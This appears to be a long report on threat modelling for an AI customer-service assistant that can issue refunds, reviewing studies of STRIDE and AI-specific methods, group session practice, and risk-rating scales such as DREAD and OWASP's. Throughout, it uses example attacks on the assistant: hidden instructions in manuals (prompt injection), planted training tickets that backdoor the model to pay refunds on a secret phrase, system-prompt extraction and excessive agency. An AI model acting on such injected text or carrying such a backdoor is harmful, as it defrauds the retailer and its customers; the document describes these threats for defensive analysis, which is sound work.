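| STPA | Losses and a control structure | Unsafe commands and their causes | None | High |

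## How many of the real threats do these methods find?

Researchers have tested only a few of these methods, usually on a single system and with few participants. Participants often missed more than half of the threats. Nobody had a complete list of the threats to any of the systems, so the researchers had to choose what to compare the results with, and the percentages depend heavily on that choice.

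### Three methods on one firm's system

In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues published the test closest to the retailer's situation. They searched a database of research papers for ways to model threats to systems that use generative AI, and got 337 results. They kept 137 after reading titles and abstracts, and eight after reading the full texts. Only two of the eight methods both suited generative AI and had been tried in a case study, so they relaxed the case-study condition to include a third. The three were the AI-as-a-Service framework, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI. Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI was also among the eight, but the researchers classed it as a method for conventional machine learning.

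The researchers applied the three methods to a small firm's system that reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for each customer. The system's diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 flows and two outside parties. They analysed only the four processes they considered AI-aided, along with the flows in and out of them. They then compared the threats from each method with OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, a list that security practitioners drew up. The table shows the categories in which they found at least one threat, with an example of each category from the retailer's assistant.

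| OWASP category | Example on the retailer's assistant | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A manual contains hidden instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | The supplier's model arrives with a backdoor | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Planted tickets link a phrase with refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
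| Improper output handling | The refund service acts on the model's output unchecked | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | The assistant can issue refunds of any size alone | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | A customer extracts the standing instructions | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Someone corrupts the index for looking up documents | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
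| Misinformation | The assistant invents a returns policy | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Very long e-mails run up the computing bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine categories that applied, and ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered the same four. In this comparison, ThreatFinderAI improved on ADMIn only by locating disclosure threats in more parts of the system. No method covered the other five categories. Two of those five, improper output handling and excessive agency, are the reason for the trust boundary in front of the retailer's refund service. A retailer that relied on one of these methods alone might never discuss that boundary.

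Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call STRIDE insufficient for such systems, but they did not run plain STRIDE on this one, so their results can't show that the newer methods find more threats than STRIDE does. For the retailer, STRIDE would raise at least one supply-chain threat, tampering with the supplier's model while it is being delivered. The researchers also decided which threats matched which categories and left a category blank when the match was unclear, so their counts may be too low.

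Seven of the firm's developers then rated the methods on seven aspects, using a six-point scale, and ThreatFinderAI came first on all of them. These are first impressions, since the developers had only read a report, and the report's comparison with OWASP's list may have influenced them. Even so, they rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for identifying important threats, although the framework had missed prompt injection, which they counted among the most valuable findings. The researchers say this is because much of ADMIn concerns attacks on models, and the firm buys its models from others.

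One developer wrote of data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own." So an incomplete method may still find threats that a team would miss. Nobody asked the developers to list threats before they read the report, so we don't know how many they would have missed.

### STRIDE on ordinary software

There is more evidence on STRIDE, though it comes from systems without machine learning. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 master's students over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 of them worked in ten teams on a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had about 50 pages of documentation and a published catalogue of "threat trees", which break each STRIDE type down into specific threats.

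Two of the researchers marked the teams' reports, using two measures:

precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ (correct threats reported + threats overlooked)

On average, 81% of the threats the student teams reported were correct (precision), but the teams found only 36% of the threats the researchers were looking for (recall). A typical team reported 21 correct threats and five incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. The students overlooked the most threats in the denial-of-service category, and about half of the repudiation threats they reported were incorrect.

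The work was slow, taking each team about 25 person-hours, half of them spent writing up the threats. Excluding the write-up, a correct threat took 33 minutes to find. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. Scandariato and colleagues calculate that one analyst would need 26 working days to check every element of the largest diagram.

The teams' results varied widely around the averages. All ten teams had the same method, training and documentation, so the result depended mostly on the team. The best team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while the weakest found eight and overlooked 52. Eight of the ten teams had a recall below 40%. The best team also drew the smallest diagram, with only seven elements.

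The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that they did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them. A team that missed most of the threats may still be satisfied with the exercise, which is a problem for Shostack's suggestion of asking participants whether they would do it again.

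In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with authentication and access controls. Precision was 76% and recall 31%, while the rate fell from 1.8 correct threats an hour to 0.5. Their diagrams were more than three times as large. These teams had written security requirements before they used STRIDE, and had assumed then that users would log in somehow. Afterwards they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real service. STRIDE probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the teams had also spent many more hours with the system, and there was no comparison group that spent those hours without STRIDE.

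*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes a repeat of a 2018 experiment that compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction, a shorter variant that might be expected to miss more threats because it covers fewer elements. Mbaka (2025), in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive*, summarises the outcome as no significant difference in productivity or precision. One variant may still be better, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference between methods when teams differ this much.

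### Looking for the serious threats first

A variant called eSTRIDE is designed to find the serious threats first, because overlooking a minor one matters less. Analysts mark the most important assets on the diagram and note whether each mainly needs to stay secret, unaltered or available. They then follow those assets from source to destination and skip the types of threat that would not endanger them. For the retailer, they might follow a refund request from the customer's e-mail to the payment company and concentrate on tampering.

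*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared eSTRIDE with STRIDE at two companies. One makes trucks and buses, and its participants knew security well. The other develops self-driving technology, and its participants were mostly security novices. At each company, two teams of three or four people analysed the same system, one using eSTRIDE and the other STRIDE.

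| | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving firm, STRIDE | Self-driving firm, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High-priority threats among them | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Time taken | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE teams, while finding threats at about the same overall rate. They did not find the high-priority threats sooner, because they spent time at the start adding information to the diagram. The STRIDE teams found more low- and medium-priority threats. The eSTRIDE team at the truck maker found every high-priority threat that the STRIDE team there found, but the eSTRIDE team at the self-driving firm missed two.

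These results favour eSTRIDE, but they come from only four teams. The researchers, some of whom had invented eSTRIDE, chose the team members, and the truck maker's eSTRIDE team had an extra trainee. Tuma, the lead author, assessed the reports. The researchers set the threat priorities themselves, consulting the companies on unclear cases. Their priorities matched the truck maker's STRIDE team's for 73% of threats, but the self-driving firm's STRIDE team's for only 32%. Different raters could therefore have produced a quite different count of high-priority threats.

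The method also assumes that serious threats lie along the paths of important assets, an assumption Tuma and colleagues did not set out to test. If the retailer gave its old tickets a low priority, an eSTRIDE team might never follow them into the fine-tuning job, and would then miss the planted backdoor.

Tuma and colleagues did not measure recall, but their figures on speed give little reason to think that recall was low in the Scandariato study because the participants were students. The professionals found between 0.7 and 1.9 correct threats per person-hour, when each team's rate is divided by its size, compared with 1.8 for the students. This is only a rough comparison because the systems and the paperwork were different.

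### Do diagrams help people to check threats?

After a team lists its threats, someone has to decide which ones are real. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed actual threats with invented ones. All the students had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, and some also had a data flow diagram.

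The data flow diagram had no significant effect on how well the students told real threats from invented ones. Mbaka's summary makes the stronger claim that the two groups were statistically equivalent, meaning any difference was smaller than a margin the researchers considered important. The students still thought the diagram was useful.

*How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result. Its 24 participants answered questions about an application's security, and their answers were 41% more correct when they had a data flow diagram with links to the source code. The most likely reason for the difference is that Mbaka and colleagues' students already had another drawing of the system, whereas Schneider and colleagues' participants had to work out the structure from the code when they didn't have the diagram.

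In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024), Mbaka and Tuma planned a further experiment to test whether people check threats better with a diagram, with advice from a language model, or with both. According to Mbaka's summary, having some extra material did not improve the results, and neither did having more of it.

A modeller who applies STRIDE needs a diagram to check for threats, and none of these experiments measured how many threats she would find without one.

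### Why completeness is hard to measure

Measuring precision only requires judging the threats that a team reported. Measuring recall also requires knowing which threats the team missed, and no list of those exists for a real system. Mbaka and Tuma similarly note that, in practice, threat analysis has no "definition of done" that analysts can use to decide when to stop.

Scandariato and colleagues built their reference list from the entries in STRIDE's threat trees that they judged applicable to the newspaper system. They counted an entry as overlooked if a team gave no example of it. The students had the same trees, so the 36% measures how thoroughly they worked through a catalogue and is weak evidence of how many real threats the catalogue contains. A threat missing from the trees could not count as overlooked. If a team thought of one anyway, the marking rules would count it as an error,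 because a correct threat had to match an entry in a tree.

The result also depends on how threats are counted. The teams gave one example of each kind of threat rather than listing every place it could occur. If Scandariato and colleagues had counted every place separately, the average diagram would have had 214 threats, and the 21 a typical team found would have been about a tenth of them.

OWASP's list has other problems. Each category counts the same, whether it contains one trivial threat or several disastrous ones. Misinformation needs no adversary, so a method for finding attacks can reasonably leave it out. The list also covers only risks connected with the language model. Under the categories in the table, a modeller would get no credit for finding the forged refund requests with STRIDE or the double refunds with STPA, although both could cost the retailer money.

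Methods also tend to score better on a checklist when they resemble it. A method that consisted of reading out OWASP's ten headings would cover all ten without revealing anything about the system. ThreatFinderAI takes some of its threats from another OWASP collection, which may have improved its result. The AI-as-a-Service framework does not list data poisoning by name, and it got a "yes" for poisoning partly because the researchers treated data poisoning as a form of tampering.

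Precision also depends on judgement. The truck maker's STRIDE team reported 27 threats, 15 of which were too vague to assess or otherwise deficient. One read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." In the 2019 version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, which covers only the truck maker, the researchers excluded those 15 and reported a precision of 100%. In the 2021 version they counted them as incorrect, which lowered the precision to 44%.

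Without a reference list, the overlap between two teams gives a rough idea of what both missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to count the fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. For threats, the formula is:

estimated total = (threats found by team A × threats found by team B) ÷ threats found by both

At the truck maker, the teams found 12 and 13 correct threats and had six in common, which gives an estimated total of 26. Together they found 19, so about seven would remain unfound. At the self-driving firm, the teams found 40 and 32, with 14 in common. The estimated total is 91, of which they found 58. On these figures, each of the four teams found between 35% and 50% of the threats.

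The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. Obvious threats tend to appear on both lists, which biases the estimated total downward. The teams here also used methods that led them to different parts of the system, which biases it upward. The formula also can't account for a threat that nobody at the company would think of.

### What a better test would need

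A better test would start with a system with known weaknesses. People with no stake in any of the methods could build a copy of the retailer's assistant and plant a list of flaws in it, such as a refund service that trusts the whole internal network, or validation tickets taken from the same archive as the training tickets. Professional testers could then attack the system and add any other flaws they found to the list. If a participating team reported a threat that wasn't listed, the testers could try it and add it if it worked. The list would no longer come from one of the methods under test, though it would still depend on what its makers could imagine.

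The people who mark the reports should not know which method each team used. Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, took a step towards this by having outside industry experts judge the quality of the results. The markers should also separate vague threats from wrong ones, and report serious threats separately from minor ones. Some teams should use plain STRIDE and others no method at all, so that researchers can tell how much a new method adds to what competent people would find anyway.

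Above all, the test would need many more teams. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two methods, at the usual 5% significance level:

teams per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between teams ÷ difference to detect)²

In the Scandariato study, the standard deviation of recall was 25 percentage points, so detecting a 20-point difference between two methods would take about 25 teams per method. If each team spent 25 hours, as the students did, that would be more than 600 hours of work per method, not counting the time to mark the results. This may be why so many of these studies use students.

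## How is a threat-modelling session with a group run?

In companies, threat modelling usually takes place in a meeting. A facilitator, most often from the security team, runs it, and the people who build the system make most of the judgements. The group agrees on what to examine, corrects a diagram of it, looks for threats, decides which ones matter and chooses who will deal with them. Results in the Scandariato study varied widely between teams using the same method, so how a group works together may matter as much as the method.

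*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of ordinary practice. It is based on interviews with 13 practitioners at seven large organisations, mostly in finance, transport and the public sector, between August 2022 and February 2023. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the study and supplied the contacts. Most of the interviewees promoted threat modelling at work, and none came from an organisation that had tried it and given up, so the account may be too favourable, although the interviewees had plenty of complaints. An earlier report for the sponsor, *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), gives more detail from the same interviews.

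### Before the meeting

The facilitator first settles the scope with the product owner, the person who decides what a development team works on next. They need to start late enough to know what the system will include, but early enough that there is less to examine and the design is easier to change. The Dutch security teams mostly started late because they were still working through a backlog of high-risk applications already in use. One exception was threat modelling done during a purchase, which interviewees said later prevented a ransomware attack.

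The retailer's whole assistant would be too much to cover in one meeting. "Everything that can lead to a refund" is a more manageable scope, and the group can cover leaked addresses in another session.

The Dutch interviewees preferred several sessions of about two hours to a single session of half a day or more. Scheduling a session could take longer than the session itself, because a few crucial people had to be free at the same time. Some teams asked for a threat model within two weeks because a deadline was near.

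The development team, the product owner and the facilitator form the core of the group. In the two write-ups of the interviews, Verreydt and colleagues list architects among the main participants, while Sion and colleagues say architects usually stay away. One interviewee invites only the architect closest to the system, because three would take the discussion in all directions. Testers, operations staff and security officers rarely have time to attend. Incident responders, who know which attacks really happen, seldom come either, although two interviewees particularly wanted them there. Managers tend to stay away because they expect the discussion to be too technical. If the organisation is buying the software, operations staff replace the developers as the main participants, and the vendor may have to supply information.

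Developers do not always attend the session. Verreydt and colleagues cite another interview study, on systems that control physical equipment, in which the security team did the analysis alone and asked developers for input. This takes less of the developers' time, but they learn less about security, and many of the Dutch interviewees considered that learning a main benefit of threat modelling.

Before the meeting, the facilitator collects whatever documents exist and may draft a diagram. Some facilitators also send out reading, though one doubted that anybody looked at it.

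### Introduction and diagram

The meeting opens with an introduction to the method, which has ranged from two or three slides to 45 minutes, more than a third of a two-hour session. The introduction is partly meant to change how developers think, since they are used to asking how a system works when everyone uses it as intended. Some also fear doing the exercise wrong, so the facilitator needs to make clear that any real threat they find is useful.

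Worked examples are risky because teams may repeat the threats in them and miss others, as one interviewee found. The retailer's facilitator could reduce this risk by taking her example from an unrelated system, such as a car park's payment machine.

Next, the group draws or corrects the diagram. Teams' documents are almost always out of date, and sometimes nobody has a complete picture of the system. When the facilitator puts up an outline, someone may point out a missing part that teammates didn't know about. One interviewee called correcting the diagram at the start of a session a bit of a waste of time, but others valued it because it made teams update their documents. A facilitator can get most of the benefit in less session time by correcting a draft with one developer beforehand, then showing it to the whole group.

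At the retailer, the engineer who runs the fine-tuning job might notice that the validation tickets are missing from the diagram, and the group would add them.

The Dutch teams used anything from whiteboard sketches to proper data flow diagrams. They generally avoided specialised threat-modelling software during the meeting, except for drawing, because it required too much detail. One interviewee did not want to tire a team with questions about which version of an encryption protocol it used.

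### Finding threats

STRIDE was the most common method, largely because it is easy to explain. The Dutch teams often used its six threat types as prompts instead of going through the diagram element by element. They also asked about entry points, likely attackers and possible attack scenarios. The facilitator challenged the team's assumptions and contributed threats that developers would not think of. Interviewees advised choosing a method in advance, since a group can otherwise spend much of its time arguing about which to use.

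This loose approach saves time, since the work of a full pass grows rapidly with the number of flows, as one interviewee complained, but nobody knows which questions the group skipped. Sessions usually end when people stop suggesting new threats or have covered every element, and Sion and colleagues found no check on quality apart from agreement among those present. Running out of ideas is weak evidence that a list is complete, because the student teams missed so much without realising it.

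Interviewees also said that teams lose interest when one or a few people dominate the session or when it becomes too technical. Many of the people who introduced threat modelling were former penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, and sessions sometimes got stuck on the level of detail a tester needs. The interviews do not show how many threats went unmentioned because quieter people did not speak. A facilitator can help quieter people contribute by asking everyone to write down threats before the discussion, then taking one from each person in turn.

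### Card games

Card games are another way to get everyone to contribute. Shostack designed the best-known game, Elevation of Privilege, at Microsoft, which released it in 2010. Each of its six suits is a STRIDE threat type, and each card briefly describes a threat. The players put a diagram of their system on the table. On her turn, a player reads out a card and scores a point if she can explain how its threat could occur in that system. The highest card in the suit wins another point, with elevation of privilege as trumps. The facilitator writes down the threats and cuts short any arguments about the score.

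At the retailer, a support manager with a tampering card might remember that staff load manuals straight from manufacturers' e-mails without checking them. She might never have raised this in an open discussion with six engineers. But the game only prompts players to consider the threats on its cards, and the original deck predates language models. Kantega, a Norwegian consultancy, has published a machine-learning version called Elevation of MLsec. A facilitator could also write a few extra cards, such as "An attacker can add text to data that the model will later learn from."

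There is little experimental evidence that such cards help a team find more threats. The closest test used a different deck, the Security Cards from the University of Washington, which prompt people to think about attackers' motives, resources and methods, and the harm to people. Forrest Shull and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, compared this deck with STRIDE and with a method based on imagined attackers. The Security Cards helped participants find almost all the types of threat, but also led to many false ones. That may be acceptable if somebody checks the list afterwards. The result is weak evidence about Elevation of Privilege, because that game's cards are more specific and its rules make players take turns.

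### Rating, owners and follow-up

Rating risks was a weak part of the Dutch sessions. It requires knowledge of both security and the business, and interviewees had little guidance on how to do it. One said that even with a way to evaluate risk, teams "would still be guessing it". Some organisations focused on finding threats and did little rating afterwards.

Risk ratings are guesses, but a facilitator can make them easier to examine by asking for likelihood and impact separately and writing down the reason for each. If the reason for a low rating is that "the refund service checks the order record", an engineer can later test whether it does. The facilitator can also collect ratings before the discussion, so that the first speaker does not influence the rest. Protection Poker, a card game for comparing estimates, is built around this idea.

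After the meeting, the facilitator usually writes a report containing the diagram, the threats, the existing defences and recommendations for the remaining problems. Some facilitators give a presentation instead, because they doubt that a long report is worth the effort. The development team then takes over responsibility, and the security team follows up on only the most severe problems.

Much of the work is lost when teams don't act on the recommendations. One interviewee described teams that did nothing because their product owner did not find the recommendations exciting enough. Some fixes depended on an outside hosting company, and others conflicted with decisions another team had already made. Teams also assumed that somebody else would deal with a problem. Penetration tests later found some of the same threats, still unfixed.

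Most interviewees nevertheless opposed strict rules, because they expected teams to follow them only as a formality. A lighter alternative is to give each important threat a named owner and a date before the session ends, and to record both in the team's existing work tracker. The facilitator can check this short list a few weeks later. This doesn't require a ticket for every threat, which one interviewee feared could mean ten thousand tickets.

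The interviewees agreed that teams should revisit their threat models, but most teams rarely did. None of the organisations had software that prompted a review when the system changed. The retailer could tie its reviews to events already in its schedule: fine-tuning on a new data source, changing model supplier, or giving the assistant a new tool.

### How typical are the Dutch organisations?

IriusRisk's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*, a larger survey of more than 60 organisations, supports parts of this account. STRIDE was the most common approach, used by 88% of respondents, but most companies combined it with elements of at least three others. Only 25% had a dashboard for their threat models, and 52% had no regular reporting to management. Threat modelling usually begins with a diagram, but only 37% of organisations named diagrams as a main source of information for identifying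 threats, according to Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*.

The survey's respondents were probably enthusiasts. Threat Modeling Connect, a community backed by the threat-modelling software vendor IriusRisk, ran the survey, which had more than 50 questions. In the discussion below the community's *The First-Ever State of Threat Modeling Report is Here*, one member put the number of complete responses at 73 and suspected selection bias because most participants followed the community. Organisations that care less about threat modelling may well report to management even less often.

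Many software projects hold no threat-modelling sessions. Kaur, Powers and colleagues interviewed 25 open-source developers for *Threat modeling is very formal, it’s very technical, and also very hard* (2025). Almost all of them (between 22 and 24) considered threats only when it occurred to them. Some kept an attacker's point of view in mind while writing code, some relied on threats they had memorised, and some applied standard defences without first asking what the threat was. Only a few regularly used a structured method.

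Most of these developers drew their systems, but the rest kept the structure in their heads. About half recorded threats mainly as separate entries in a public issue tracker, which makes it hard to see all the threats to a project at once. Many of the projects depend on volunteers who have little time, work far apart and have no security specialist to ask. Kaur and colleagues recruited mostly from projects where security matters and excluded developers who never thought about threats, so practice elsewhere is probably even less structured.

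This affects companies that do hold sessions. If the retailer's assistant uses an open-source library to search its documents, the facilitator should not assume that the library comes with a threat model. Somebody at the retailer may have to create one.

### What changes for machine learning

A session on ordinary software can often manage with the developers and someone from security. For the assistant, the developers may know how the program calls the model but not what it learned from. The retailer needs at least three more kinds of knowledge in the room:

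- **Data:** someone who knows who wrote the tickets, how staff record their outcomes, and which tickets go into training.
- **Model:** someone who knows how the fine-tuning and its tests work, and what the model does when its input is strange.
- **Product:** someone who knows the refund policy, what fraud looks like in practice, and how much damage a wrong refund or a wrongly refused one would do.

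One person may cover more than one of these. The model's supplier knows things that nobody at the retailer does, but is unlikely to send an engineer to the meeting. The facilitator can send the supplier written questions beforehand and record an assumption for each one left unanswered.

Security staff and model builders tend to miss different things. A security specialist may look for a break-in and overlook that customers can add to the training data by sending e-mails. She may also expect a fix to work every time, as an access check does. A model builder may know that odd training examples can distort a model but treat them as a data-quality problem, without asking who would profit from planting them. He may also not have considered which programs can reach the refund service.

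Studies of practitioners give some support for this, more so for the model builders. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) summarise several in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. In interviews at 28 organisations, researchers found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. A second study, of 72 participants, found that machine-learning practitioners put functionality first and had low awareness of security and privacy threats. A third found that practitioners at small companies often confused ordinary security problems with attacks on the model itself. A fourth team interviewed 21 people and identified a lack of exposure to such attacks, and to tools for dealing with them, as a main obstacle.

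Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals. Those with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning showed no significant link with concern. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the p-values for work experience were 0.035 in security and 0.056 in machine learning, just either side of the customary 0.05 threshold. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed if no real link existed. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left only two people for comparison. The survey also measured concern, not the ability to find threats.

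Model builders and security specialists can help each other if the facilitator makes them explain what they mean. When a model builder says "we retrain on resolved tickets", the facilitator can ask who decides that a ticket is resolved. When a security specialist proposes filtering out malicious e-mails, the model builder can say how often the filter is likely to fail.

### Dividing the rating among roles

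In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further and assign each part of the rating to a different specialist. SecMLOps is their framework for building security into every stage of a machine-learning system's life. They applied it, using STRIDE on a data flow diagram, to a system that detects pedestrians in camera images.

A security engineer responsible for machine learning facilitated the sessions. The solution architect, who designs the overall system, mapped its components, and the data scientist identified weaknesses specific to the model. For each threat, the security engineer then rated likelihood from known attack patterns, the architect assessed the impact on the system, and the engineer who runs the deployed model estimated the operational consequences. The ratings formed a matrix of 16 elements by six threat types, with a letter for likelihood and a colour for impact.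 Six of the 96 entries had a high likelihood, and five of those concerned the source of the images or the flow that brought them into the system.

Dividing the work this way addresses the Dutch complaint that rating requires several kinds of knowledge, and nobody has to guess about anything outside their own field. But because only one person rates each part, the group can't tell whether another competent person would have disagreed. The matrix has no separate entry for the operational estimate, so a reader can't see how it affected the result.

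Who should rate likelihood is also debatable. The security engineer may know how often attackers try something, but whether the attack works depends partly on the model, which the data scientist knows better. Zhang and colleagues describe a later discussion in which the data scientist showed that the model was vulnerable to small, calculated changes in an image, and the team then prioritised training it to resist them. In their experiments, such changes raised the share of pedestrians that an undefended model missed from 9.9% to 35.6%, by their measure. The retailer could gather similar evidence before its own session by testing a manual that contains hidden instructions.

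Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pedestrian system from published research, and they do not identify the people who filled the roles. The case is therefore better evidence that the work can be divided this way than that the division produces good ratings in a company. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that small teams would have to combine some of the roles.

Researchers rarely observe threat modelling directly. Kaur and colleagues mention a field study at New York City's Cyber Command, where researchers taught staff a method and then watched how they used it. They also describe two groups of researchers who gave practitioners invented scenarios and found that experts often thought of defences before considering the risk. Neither kind of study shows how a machine-learning team behaves in its own routine sessions. Most evidence about those sessions comes from interviews and surveys, which are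 a poor way to learn who interrupted whom or which threats the group dropped.

### A two-hour agenda for the retailer

The following agenda is an untested illustration. Seven people attend: the facilitator, a developer of the assistant, the engineer who runs the fine-tuning, the person responsible for the ticket archive, an engineer from the refund service, the product owner, and a support manager who deals with fraud. The facilitator has already drafted the diagram and limited the scope to whatever can lead to a refund.

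| Minutes | The group | The facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Hears the scope and the six STRIDE types | Shows three slides and an example from an unrelated system |
| 10–25 | Corrects the diagram | Follows one e-mail to a refund and then into the archive, asking who can change the text at each step |
| 25–35 | Writes down threats in silence | Collects the notes and groups the duplicates |
| 35–75 | Discusses four places for ten minutes each: the customer's e-mail, the manuals, the refund request, and the tickets used for fine-tuning | Asks the quieter people first and moves long technical arguments to a separate list |
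| 75–80 | Chooses eight threats to rate | Lets each person mark three, and keeps the rest on record |
| 80–100 | Rates the eight threats, at two and a half minutes each | Collects written ratings of likelihood and impact before anyone speaks, then notes the range and the reasons |
| 100–115 | Agrees on an owner, a next step and a date for each threat | Insists on a person's name rather than a team's |
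| 115–120 | Sets the date of the next session | Reads back the decisions and says when the report will arrive |

People may leave a rating blank if they don't know enough to judge. The support manager can say how much a wave of false refund claims would cost, but she has no basis for rating the chance that a backdoor survives fine-tuning. The facilitator can use the blanks to decide whom to ask afterwards, but a "medium" given out of politeness would look like an informed rating.

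Choosing eight threats is already a rough form of rating, and a threat that only one person understands may get a single mark and be left out. To prevent this, the facilitator can let anyone add one threat to the list if they can explain in a sentence how the attack would work. If the additions take the list past eight, the group would need to rate faster or finish the rest later.

Two weeks after the meeting, the facilitator asks each owner what has happened. The next session covers what this one left out, starting with replies that might contain another customer's address.

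## What scales are engineers given, and what do the scores mean?

The retailer's facilitator collects written ratings of likelihood and impact, which she can compare only if everyone has used the same scale. On some of the scales available to security teams, raters pick a word such as "low" or "critical". On others they give numbers, which somebody then adds, averages or multiplies, and the result can look much more exact than the judgements behind it.

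### Likelihood-by-impact matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The rater picks a level of each, and the cell where they meet gives the rating. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use a five-by-five matrix in their 2026 version of STRIDE-AI. Likelihood runs from 1, for attacks that need large resources and have no public tools, to 5, for attacks that almost anyone can run with automated tools. Impact runs from 1, for a negligible loss of quality, to 5, which includes leaks of personal data. The risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low.

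Prompt injection on their test chatbot scored 4 × 5 = 20. After their defences made attacks succeed far less often, they lowered the likelihood to 2, and the rating fell from critical to medium. Some reduction was clearly right, but a 2 is hard to derive from their scale, because its likelihood levels describe the attacker's tools and expertise rather than how often the attack works.

Because the scores are multiplied, an attack with a likelihood of 1 can score at most 5 and therefore always rates low. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give poisoning a model's weights as an example of likelihood 1, so even a catastrophic case would rate low.

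### DREAD

DREAD, the scheme that Mauri and Damiani used for the solar company, came from Microsoft and has five questions instead of two. A textbook chapter, *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), traces it to Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team and to a 2003 book by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc. The rater scores each question from 0 to 10, and the chapter defines some of the scores. For exploitability, 2.5 means the attacker needs advanced programming and networking skills, and 10 means the attacker needs only a web browser. The chapter adds up the five scores. Other versions take the mean, which puts threats in the same order.

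Suppose the retailer's team scores two threats: prompt injection by a customer who wants a refund, and planted tickets that train the model to pay out when it is given a secret phrase.

| | Prompt injection | Poisoned tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Damage potential: how much harm would it do? | 6 | 9 |
| Reproducibility: how easily can the attacker repeat it? | 9 | 5 |
| Exploitability: how little skill does it take? | 8 | 5 |
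| Affected users: how many people would it touch? | 4 | 9 |
| Discoverability: how easily would an attacker find it? | 9 | 3 |
| **Mean of all five** | **7.2** | **6.2** |
| **Mean without Discoverability** | **6.75** | **7.0** |

Prompt injection ranks first when all five questions are scored, but the poisoned tickets rank first when Discoverability is left out. If the retailer fixes every threat that scores above 6.5, it will fix the poisoned tickets only under the four-question version, even though neither threat has changed.

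Each version can be defended. An attack that nobody has found yet is less likely to happen this month, so ignoring discoverability discards information about likelihood. But in *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack points out that a flaw's discoverability can go from 1 on Monday to 10 on Tuesday because somebody has published it. If a fraudster described the ticket trick on a forum, its discoverability score would rise from 3 to 10 and its mean score from 6.2 to 7.6. Shostack adds that people tend to underestimate how easily others will discover flaws in their own product.

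He also thinks raters will be inconsistent in the middle of the scale, where nobody can say what separates a damage score of 6 from a 7. With a cut-off at 6.5, that difference can decide whether anyone fixes the problem.

### OWASP's sixteen factors

The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology divides likelihood and impact into factors. Likelihood has eight: the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and numbers, how easy the flaw is to discover and to exploit, how well known it is, and whether the defenders would notice an attack. Technical impact and business impact have four each. Every factor has a few described options worth between 0 and 9 points. The rater averages the likelihood factors and the impact factors separately, using the business impact factors if she knows enough about them and the technical ones otherwise. An average below 3 is low, 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high.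 A three-by-three matrix combines the likelihood and impact levels into an overall severity.

In OWASP's worked example, the severity is high if raters use the technical impact scores and low if they use the business impact scores. Seven of the example's sixteen scores are not among the options OWASP lists, which will probably cause some confusion about whether raters may use unlisted scores.

For prompt injection by a customer, the retailer might choose 1 for skill (the attack needs none, so the attackers have none), 4 for motive, 9 for opportunity, 9 for numbers, 7 for ease of discovery, 5 for ease of exploitation, 9 for awareness and 3 for detection. The average is 5.875, or medium. If the business impact is low, the overall severity is low.

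That result depends on the skill factor, which strangely awards 1 point for attackers with no technical skills and 9 for attackers who can do penetration testing. If the retailer imagined penetration testers writing the same e-mail, the likelihood would rise to 6.875 and the severity to medium. An attack that anyone can carry out therefore scores lower when the rater pictures ordinary people doing it. Raters can avoid this by following OWASP's instruction to assume the worst-case attacker. OWASP acknowledges years of debate about the skill factor, refuses further edits on the subject, and refers readers to more established methods.

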